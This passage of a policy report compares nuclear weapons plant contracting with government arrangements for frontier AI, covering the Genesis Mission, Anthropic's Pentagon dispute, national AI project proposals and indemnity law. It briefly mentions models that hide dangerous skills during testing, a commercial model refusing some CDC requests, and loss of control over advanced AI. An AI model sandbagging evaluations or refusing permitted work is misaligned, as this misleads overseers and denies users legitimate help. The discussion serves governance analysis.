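Cost forecasts initially improved after the change. In 2015 the Authority expected nine major projects to exceed their design-stage budgets by 60%. By 2018 the forecast overrun was 29%, or £913 million, according to Energy Voice's *900m Sellafield decom overspend warning from National Audit Office*. The Authority had also canceled three projects after spending £586 million on them. Some of the improvement may have begun under the consortium, since the site's costs in 2014–15 were already slightly below plan.

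The later record is worse. The National Audit Office's *Sellafield nuclear site not yet achieving value for money* reported in 2024 that the site had shown for the first time that it could remove its most hazardous waste, but was not removing it fast enough. Four projects under way in 2018 were well over budget and late.

The expected dates for emptying two of the old facilities have moved under every kind of owner. The 2018 and 2025 dates come from The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*:

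| Facility | 2007, public owner | 2011, consortium | 2014, consortium | 2018, public owner | 2025, public owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile fuel cladding silo | 2016 | 2023 | 2033 | 2030 | 2036 at the earliest |
| First-generation Magnox storage pond | 2015 | 2034 | 2033 | 2033 | 2045, and at risk |

Part of the slippage under the consortium was a correction, because the 2007 dates were never realistic and the Authority rejected that plan as undeliverable. But the delays of six and 12 years since 2018 occurred when no private owner was earning a fee. The Authority now owned the company as well as paying for its work. The Public Accounts Committee (2025) recalled its predecessor's 2018 finding that neither the Authority nor its sponsoring department was holding Sellafield to account effectively.

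## AI companies' work for the US government, 2025–2026

Private companies own the most capable AI models, and US federal agencies buy or borrow access to them. The government has no AI counterpart to Hanford or Sellafield. The closest is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which brings AI companies into laboratories that contractors already run. The Defense Department also has contracts with frontier labs. In 2026, one of those contracts led to a public fight over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its product.

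### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Members of his administration compared it in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

The two projects divide ownership differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Energy Department to build a research platform from federal supercomputers and data. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, adds experimental facilities and production capabilities. The state therefore owns much of the equipment and the scientific data, as it did at Hanford. But the companies lend access to their models and cloud computers, and nothing suggests they are giving up ownership. The executive order left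 the ownership and licensing of new inventions to later policies.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists all 17 of its national laboratories as members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, along with five nuclear weapons plants and sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Contractors operate 16 of the laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. The AI companies supply tools to these sites but do not manage them, so their role is closer to an equipment supplier's than to DuPont's.

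Federal funding for the Genesis Mission has grown quickly. The Energy Department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 and offered another $293 million to research teams in March 2026, according to GovConWire. In July 2026, the White House reported total federal commitments of more than $5 billion, with more than 15 agencies taking part (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

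In October 2026, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, respectively, and the frontier lab OpenAI pledged $200 million. The other eight, including Google and the frontier lab Anthropic, pledged the remaining $700 million.

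Little of this appears to be cash. Google's $40 million pledge in July, for example, consisted of cloud credits and tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. Such pledges may cost the companies much less than their stated value. If a company spends $40 to supply computing that it sells for $100, a $200 million pledge of computing would cost it $80 million.

The companies hope to earn the money back. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology firm Thoughtworks, who said investment would come first, "and then the revenue will flow". One executive cannot speak for the whole industry, but the funding rules support his account. Large teams had to include a private partner to compete for the $293 million. In the first 278 team awards, companies outnumbered universities, national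 laboratories and nonprofits. IBM, which pledged up to $50 million in access to quantum computers, will lead one of the projects.

Unlike a weapons contractor, a Genesis partner spends money up front and depends on the government's goodwill for a return. It has no production bonus to gain by cutting corners, but it has a strong reason to avoid displeasing the government.

### Defense contracts with frontier labs

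In mid-2025 the Defense Department's AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years. The department's notice described OpenAI's as a fixed-amount award for prototypes, which means the company must absorb any extra costs. The department committed only about $2 million at signing, so OpenAI may receive much less than $200 million.

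In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which makes purchases for federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would supply its model Claude to all three branches of government for one dollar. DuPont also charged a dollar, but the government reimbursed all of DuPont's costs. An AI company that charges a dollar has to cover its own computing costs, presumably in the hope of winning customers who will later pay full price.

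Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they receive a version for national security work. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud companies then test the model before approving it for use. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Unlike the operator of a weapons plant, who controls the work every day, an AI supplier has no control over the copy it has delivered.

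### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026, the terms allowed many other sensitive uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it would probably learn of a violation only if somebody told it.

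In fall 2025 the Defense Department wanted Claude for a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude might gather more of this data than the user intended.

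Part of this was an engineer's warning about a product's limits, much like DuPont's warnings about untested reactors. The rest was a judgment about what the law should allow, which the department considered a matter for itself and Congress. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national defense and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the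 government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. The ban also applied to the nuclear weapons complex, where the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its own teams to pause projects that used the company's models.

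Anthropic told the court that, without protection from these measures, its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement. A supplier that expects to lose only the contract can calculate how much it would lose by refusing on principle. Hegseth's order also threatened much of Anthropic's business with other companies, and every other AI supplier could see how much refusing might cost.

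### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The department had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had backed away from most of that argument, conceding that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It still said it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a new contract. She held that the government had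 illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries.

Michael had also complained that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations. He later explained that its leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role. Still, the department had a practical objection, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to grant an exception.

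Anthropic fared worse in the Washington case, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" in their order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In June the department reconsidered the designation and upheld it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

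On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause a mission to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two courts applied different laws and also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

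A sudden shutdown seems unlikely, given the evidence in California that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. A model might still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department can check for such refusals when it tests a model before use.

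At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors, so it is not a reason for the government to exclude only Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

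Outside opinion divided along similar lines. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had criticized Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses, but accepted that a company may decline the government's business. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling allowed more kinds of conduct to count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

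On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

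The request was still pending in late November, and Anthropic entered December 2026 with one ruling in its favor and one against it. The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the law the appeals court considered. Lin's decision blocks the other designation, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The designation Lin struck down was narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. The government's lawyers had told her court that the designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

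The rest of the government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. By October the company was contributing to the Genesis Mission.

### Whether a supplier can hold its customer to a limit

As far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, Anthropic kept its own model out of the uses it opposed, but it did not bind the Pentagon to avoid those uses. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day the government broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was criticizing a direct competitor.

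Even a complete victory in court would not have stopped the department from replacing Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another AI vendor and could lawfully end its contracts with the company. A supplier's refusal protects the public only if the customer cannot easily find a replacement. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, force a company to comply or build its own model. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only as individuals.

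Anthropic went further than DuPont or General Electric, which kept working at Hanford after the government rejected their precautions, and it suffered greater consequences as a result.

The comparison with Hanford is imperfect because Anthropic's limits concerned how its product could be used, while DuPont argued about the safety of the plant and had no say over where the Army dropped the bomb. A government might listen more readily to a lab that wanted to delay training a dangerous model, since the model would endanger the government too. But the appeals court accepted that a supplier's restrictions can make the supplier unreliable, and officials could make the same argument about a lab that stopped work over a hazard.

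### Private talks, shares and resident evaluators

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The companies were also proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. Secrecy may be reasonable if publishing a safeguard would help people defeat it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the measures work, or whether a company softened its advice to protect its sales.

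The government has also considered owning part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Trump spoke of giving the public a share in them, so that it "essentially becomes a partner". Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and a fund would pass the profits on to Americans. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Nobody had settled the size of the stakes, though Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50%. The government had already agreed in May to take shares in nine quantum computing companies in return for about $2 billion in grants.

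A government that owns shares in an AI company has different incentives from one that owns a weapons plant. The Energy Department made no profit from plutonium, but a government shareholder would gain from the company's sales. If the government held 10% of a lab, a safety rule that reduced the lab's value by $10 billion would cost the government $1 billion. The rule might still be worth having if it prevented a disaster, but the officials writing it would have a new reason to hesitate. If the fund paid dividends to households, voters would also have a reason to hesitate.

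Outside evaluators now work inside two of the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared the METR employees to bank examiners who work full-time at the banks they inspect. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

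In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These evaluators have better access than regulators had at Rocky Flats before the 1989 raid. But their access depends on agreements with the companies, and they cannot order a lab to stop. A legal right to information would be more secure, although the Energy Department has refused requests from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has such a right. If a lab's work became classified, evaluators without security clearances could lose access to it even if the company had promised them access.

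The table compares these arrangements with a typical American nuclear weapons plant.

| | Weapons plant | Genesis Mission | Defense contracts with frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns the site, equipment and product | The state owns the laboratories and their data; companies own the models and cloud computers they lend | The company owns the model; the department uses a copy |
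| Payment | Costs, usually with a fee on top | Companies contribute tools and credits; agencies fund research teams | OpenAI's award is a fixed amount; each 2025 agreement has a $200 million ceiling |
| Indemnity | Price-Anderson covers nuclear accidents up to a cap | Laboratory operators keep their nuclear indemnity; no similar law covers harm from AI | No law like Price-Anderson covers harm from AI |
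| Secrecy | The state classifies the work, but the operator sees most of it | Ranges from ordinary science to nuclear security | The department can hide its use of the model from the company that made it |
| Outside inspection | The Safety Board advises; states can enforce waste law | The same bodies oversee nuclear safety and waste where they have authority, but not AI models | The department and cloud companies test the models; evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms agreed with each company |
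| Freedom to refuse | The operator can leave, but the plant and most of the staff stay | A company can decline to contribute, at the risk of losing later business | A company can decline the work, but Anthropic's refusal led to a ban that it is still fighting in court |

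## Proposals for a national AI project run by private companies

The United States has not hired a frontier lab to build a model on a federal site. But officials have talked about AI in wartime terms for at least two years, so the government would probably want a national AI project done quickly. Gibbons (2026) collects examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". President Trump's order on the Genesis Mission called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* points out that he could have chosen the Apollo program or the Human Genome Project, neither of which built a weapon. According to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial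 or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

### Who would own, run, pay for and inspect it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the idea in "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will take charge of the race to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The main reasons are that no startup could keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing, but Boeing is closer to an ordinary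 supplier than to the operator of a government-owned plant. The chapter does not specify a fee or who would pay for an accident.

Harris and Harris (2025), who run the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Because most of them doubted that the government could manage such a project day to day, the report proposes a more exact division of work, in which the labs would build the models while the Energy Department supervised and closely monitored security and whether people could control the AI.

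The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris therefore think the government could not pay for the whole project. Investors would fund the work that makes models more capable and profit from any model the project could safely sell. The government would fund security, oversight and AI control research, which investors have little reason to support. At Hanford, by contrast, the government paid for both the plutonium and the precautions, and DuPont had no prospect of sales. In their sections on ownership and funding, Harris and Harris do not set an operator's fee or assign liability.

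Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project that includes American allies. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost in return for access. The US government would make the main decisions and guard the data centers, which would be in the United States. Allies and companies could object or leave. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility, and the national project ranks first only on security. These rankings are one author's judgments, and Belfield concedes that the F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield would include companies on the grounds that they will cooperate willingly only if they can profit,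 but proposes no fee formula or liability rule.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about a project under direct government control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize the work, but suggests ways to make it less dangerous if it does. The main suggestion is a law requiring a board of technical experts to approve any large training run before it starts. None of the paper's seven safety features concerns fees or liability.

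The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* is the proposal closest to a GOCO laboratory in legal form, and it has the most modest task. It calls for a federally funded research center, the same type of institution as Los Alamos, under the Commerce Department and run by an outside organization. The laboratory would mainly test models that others had trained, starting with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan recommends that the sponsor set "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory, which is how Ramey described the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts in the 1960s. Its list of costs includes no operator's fee and nothing for liability.

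Instead of starting a single project, the government might add controls one at a time as its security fears grew, which some analysts call soft nationalization. It might start with contracts, then place officials inside the labs, then require permission for large training runs, and later take board seats or a share with a veto. Each step would bring its own terms, so soft nationalization implies no particular fee or liability rule. At the far end of the range, Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take the companies over because oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

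| Proposal | Owner | Operator | Who pays | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A joint venture, with shares unsettled | Merged labs under government command | Congress, which would provide trillions for chips and power | Congress, which might also confirm key officials |
| Harris and Harris | A public-private partnership, with shares unsettled | The labs | Investors for capability; the government for security, control and oversight | The Energy Department, with direct access to researchers |
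| Belfield | A partnership of governments and companies | Companies, with Washington deciding | Allied governments, technology companies and investors | Participating governments, perhaps with an international agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The US government | Government staff and contractors | The government, by implication | A board with binding powers, auditors and a risk team |
| Soft nationalization | The companies, perhaps with state shares | The companies | Mostly investors | Officials inside the labs and licensing agencies |
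| Federation of American Scientists | The Commerce Department as sponsor | An outside organization | Congress, through the department's budget | The department's AI standards center |

### Objections to control and to the comparison

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to every version of a national AI project that gives the government a share or control. Thierer sees a market as a way of discovering which ideas work, and argues that officials who owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and technical methods deserved support, leaving the rest to decline. Thierer believes general taxes and regulations could deal with the risks instead.

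A weapons plant lost little by giving up this kind of discovery, because it made known parts to a fixed design. AI methods change much faster, so a project that absorbed every leading lab could lose a great deal. The loss would depend on how much AI development continued outside the project. A small federal testing laboratory would not displace any other developer. At the other extreme, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether the law reaches that far.

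Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison itself. A president can launch nuclear weapons and kill millions within the hour, whereas the head of an AI company releases a product that does harm later, when other people use it to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. The comparison is still useful in one respect, because in both cases a single person makes decisions that could affect millions. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more broadly that people cite historical episodes that ended tolerably and draw comfort from them without saying so. The objection also applies to the weapons plants, since the 1969 fire at Rocky Flats stopped short of the disaster officials feared.

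### Would a national project speed up the race?

The first Manhattan Project may have helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argued that American scientists "mistakenly thought they were in a race" with Germany, and that if they had not rushed, the Soviet Union could not have stolen the secrets and built its own bomb so quickly. Better intelligence in 1942 might have revealed the mistake, but decision-makers did not have it.

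In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) expect that a secret military program like the Manhattan Project would provoke the militarized race with China that the United States wants to avoid, and they doubt that America would win it. China is good at building data centers and power stations on a huge scale, and it planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They recommend something like the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today, so the two models differ in openness rather than size.

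Harris and Harris concede that nobody could hide the power consumption of a superintelligence data center, so China would learn of the project at once, speed up its own and try to sabotage the American one. But they argue that China is already going about as fast as it can, and cite a Chinese plan to invest $275 billion in AI infrastructure. That figure is adjusted for lower Chinese prices, and at the ordinary exchange rate it is about $137 billion. Either sum is large, but China might still be able to spend more if it felt threatened.

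Harris and Harris argue more convincingly that faster American progress also helps China if Chinese agents can already copy what American labs produce. They therefore want the project to secure the labs before it speeds up research, and the Soviet theft of atomic secrets supports putting security first. But they also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI programs from its first day. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, uniting the American labs reduces the danger only if hostility toward the foreign rival does not rise to match, and sabotage would almost certainly raise it.

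### How well AI fits the weapons-plant contract

The government was the only lawful buyer of plutonium for bombs, but frontier labs sell to businesses and the public, and most would want to continue. Having these customers might make a lab more careful, since it would have a reputation to protect, as DuPont did. It also gives the lab a reason to hurry that the government cannot remove by changing the fee it pays.

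Much depends on what the lab may keep from the work. DuPont handed over the plutonium and gave up its patents. A contract could likewise give the government ownership of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training. The government would find it much harder to take back what the engineers had learned, and most of the proposals do not try to. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to develop civilian products once the emergency has passed, as Boeing drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner. Belfield imagines licensed companies adapting a central model for their own countries, much as power stations buy low-enriched uranium from a central plant. A fixed fee left a weapons contractor almost indifferent to delay, but a lab that hoped to sell a version of what it was building would still care about delay.

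The site itself is a better match. Harris and Harris say that an attack costing only $20,000 could close some multibillion-dollar data centers for six months. Several teams have tentatively concluded that engineers could not bring an existing center up to the necessary standard. A new federal site with guards, cleared staff and no personal phones would address this weakness, and governments have long experience of running such places.

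However, an inventory check can reveal stolen plutonium but not copied model weights, because the original weights remain in place. Securing the site also protects less of the necessary knowledge. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* points out that AI, unlike the wartime bomb, rests on known mathematics and designs, so a rival with enough chips can do much of the work elsewhere. Once the project releases a model to the public, site security cannot prevent people from misusing it.

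An award fee requires somebody to score safety, which was already difficult at Rocky Flats. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill, or behave well until the test is over, a problem plutonium inspectors did not face. Developers also cannot yet make a complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, for models much more advanced than today's. Harris and Harris complain that commercial pressure already leads labs to treat good behavior as a product metric and neglect whether anyone can control the system. A fee that paid for test scores could make this worse by drawing effort away from whatever the tests don't measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom argued about paying teachers for test scores.

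Government ownership solved a shortage of capital in 1940, but AI companies have plenty of investors. Belfield projected in 2024 that a frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and that the computers to run it would cost about ten times as much. Buying out the companies at market prices would cost trillions. The government would therefore be only one of a lab's several sources of money, and the lab could give little weight to the contractor's fee.

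New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Unlike the civil service, a private operator can pay those salaries, which is probably the best reason to use a contractor. But if the government replaced a careless lab, the researchers, unlike most workers at a weapons plant, could stay with the lab or join a competitor, so the threat of replacement would be less believable.

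Tight security would drive some researchers away. Belfield describes windowless rooms, intrusive vetting and having to get permission to attend foreign conferences, and Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. Classification would also limit what researchers could say when they leave. Sinha reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone with a security clearance could also resign publicly, but could not lawfully explain any reasons that were secret.

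The last difference is whether money can repair the harm. Money can clean up a contaminated field or buy a neighbor's house, even if it arrives decades late. It could also pay for some AI accidents, and indemnity would matter for those. But no payment could repair a permanent loss of control over AI more capable than its makers. Reactor licensing is the useful comparison for that kind of harm. Before anyone switches a reactor on, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

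### A contract for one training run

Suppose a frontier lab trains a model in a federal data center. The government owns the building, the chips and the finished weights. It reimburses $10 billion of costs and offers an award fee of up to $300 million. Safety makes up 20% of the score, as it sometimes did at Rocky Flats, so it is worth up to $60 million. Another $100 million depends on starting the next, larger training run on time. The lab is allowed to use what it learns in its own products and expects to earn an extra $4 billion a year from them.

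A test then suggests that the model is hiding its skill at breaking into computers. The safety staff want three months to find out why before the next run. Aschenbrenner describes almost the same decision, but in his version there are also intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

The government would pay for the idle time. Waiting would still cost the lab its $100 million for punctuality and about $1 billion in delayed commercial profit, and would earn it at most $60 million for safety. The next table gives the effect of waiting under these terms and three alternatives, in millions of dollars:

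| Contract terms | Safety fee | Schedule fee | Commercial profit | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award fee as above, free commercial use | +60 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,040 |
| Entire award fee depends on safety, free commercial use | +300 | 0 | −1,000 | −700 |
| Fixed fee, free commercial use | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Fixed fee, no commercial use until the problem is fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

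The numbers are invented, but even an award fee devoted wholly to safety could outweigh the commercial profit only if that profit were less than a third as large. The clause on commercial rights therefore matters more than the fee. In the last row, the lab can sell nothing based on the work until it has solved the problem, so it gains nothing by starting early. The government would find this clause hard to enforce, because engineers could remember the methods and share them with the lab's commercial teams.

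If the lab had nothing to gain for itself, it would do as the government asked, and whether the failed test caused a delay would then depend on the clauses that bind the government. One of these clauses must define failure. If the contract leaves the result to an official's overall judgment, that official can find reasons to be generous, as the Rocky Flats manager did in 1991 by adding ten points to EG&G's score. A threshold that the parties set before the test is harder to relax. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have a team with no part in managing the risk estimate it.

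The contract must also specify who can stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any Toyota factory worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Because this carries some risk of sabotage, the alternative is to let staff request a pause and require a quick answer. In either case, the contract should extend the deadlines for earning the fee by the length of the pause. Otherwise every halt would cost the lab money, and managers may hold that against the person who called it.

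The restart clause matters even more because it determines what happens when people disagree or do nothing. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise, so weapons work has continued while it has had a single member. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a new board whose members the president and Senate would choose in the same way, but which would have the power to refuse. The lab would have to present a safety case, and the board would have to accept it by a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, two opposing members or two empty seats could block the next run. An administration that wanted to move fast would then have a reason to fill the seats quickly, though it might choose members who also wanted to move fast or ask Congress to weaken the rule.

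The contract or the law must also settle whether anyone can overrule the board. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the president the power to stop a run at once but leaves the decision to resume with the board. If the energy secretary could waive a failed test on national security grounds, the result could be the same as when the Atomic Energy Commission rejected General Electric's request for longer cooling times. Requiring the secretary to sign the waiver and send it to Congress would make the secretary personally answerable for the decision, but it would not prevent that result.

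Finally, the lab might refuse to start the run. A contract could promise that a lab that refused would keep its fee and its other federal business. Anthropic had no such protection in its dispute with the Pentagon. Even so, the government would own the weights and the data center and could invite another lab to take over. If the leading labs had already merged, as Aschenbrenner expects, the government would have no comparable lab to invite, and a refusal would be much harder to ignore.

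## Proposals to indemnify AI developers

The main proposals for a national AI project do not settle who would pay if the work harmed outsiders. The Price-Anderson Act covers only nuclear incidents, so it would not help. A lab working for the Defense Department would probably ask for an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958. Several writers want a new law for AI instead, and most of them take commercial reactors rather than weapons plants as their model.

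### What Public Law 85-804 allows

The law lets the president authorize certain agencies to set aside ordinary contracting rules when this would help national defense. At first, agencies could promise only money that Congress had already appropriated. President Nixon lifted that limit in 1971 for indemnities against risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", a phrase that does not exclude AI.

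The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* sets out the procedure for requesting indemnity. The contractor describes the risk and lists its insurance. Officials must then state that the indemnity would help national defense, that the contractor's possible liability exceeds the insurance it could reasonably buy, and that the contractor meets the government's safety requirements. Only the head of the agency can approve the request, and the decision is final. The eligible agencies include the Defense and Commerce Departments, so a federal AI testing laboratory under Commerce might qualify.

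Congress has little say in the decision to indemnify. An agency must normally notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days before it commits more than $150 million under the law, but indemnities are exempt. The regulation forbids any use of the law that "encourages carelessness and laxity", but doesn't explain how an official would recognize such a use. Agencies must also use any other adequate legal authority first. *Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (Grad, 1988) lists a separate law for military research contracts, and that law might fit some AI work better.

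The standard contract clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). It covers outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage, with no upper limit. If senior managers commit willful misconduct, the contractor loses its cover for the government's own claims and for its own property. It keeps its cover for outsiders' claims, as in the nuclear clause that Guttman quoted, and for claims that the government acquires by paying the victims. The clause therefore appears to rule out the kind of recovery from reckless contractors that Congress debated in the 1980s.

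The Energy Department's operating contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory already includes this indemnity clause, according to the laboratory's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2020). With federal approval, the operator can extend the indemnity to its subcontractors. An AI company working as a subcontractor at such a laboratory could therefore be indemnified without contracting directly with the government, if the operator's contract defined the AI risk as unusually hazardous.

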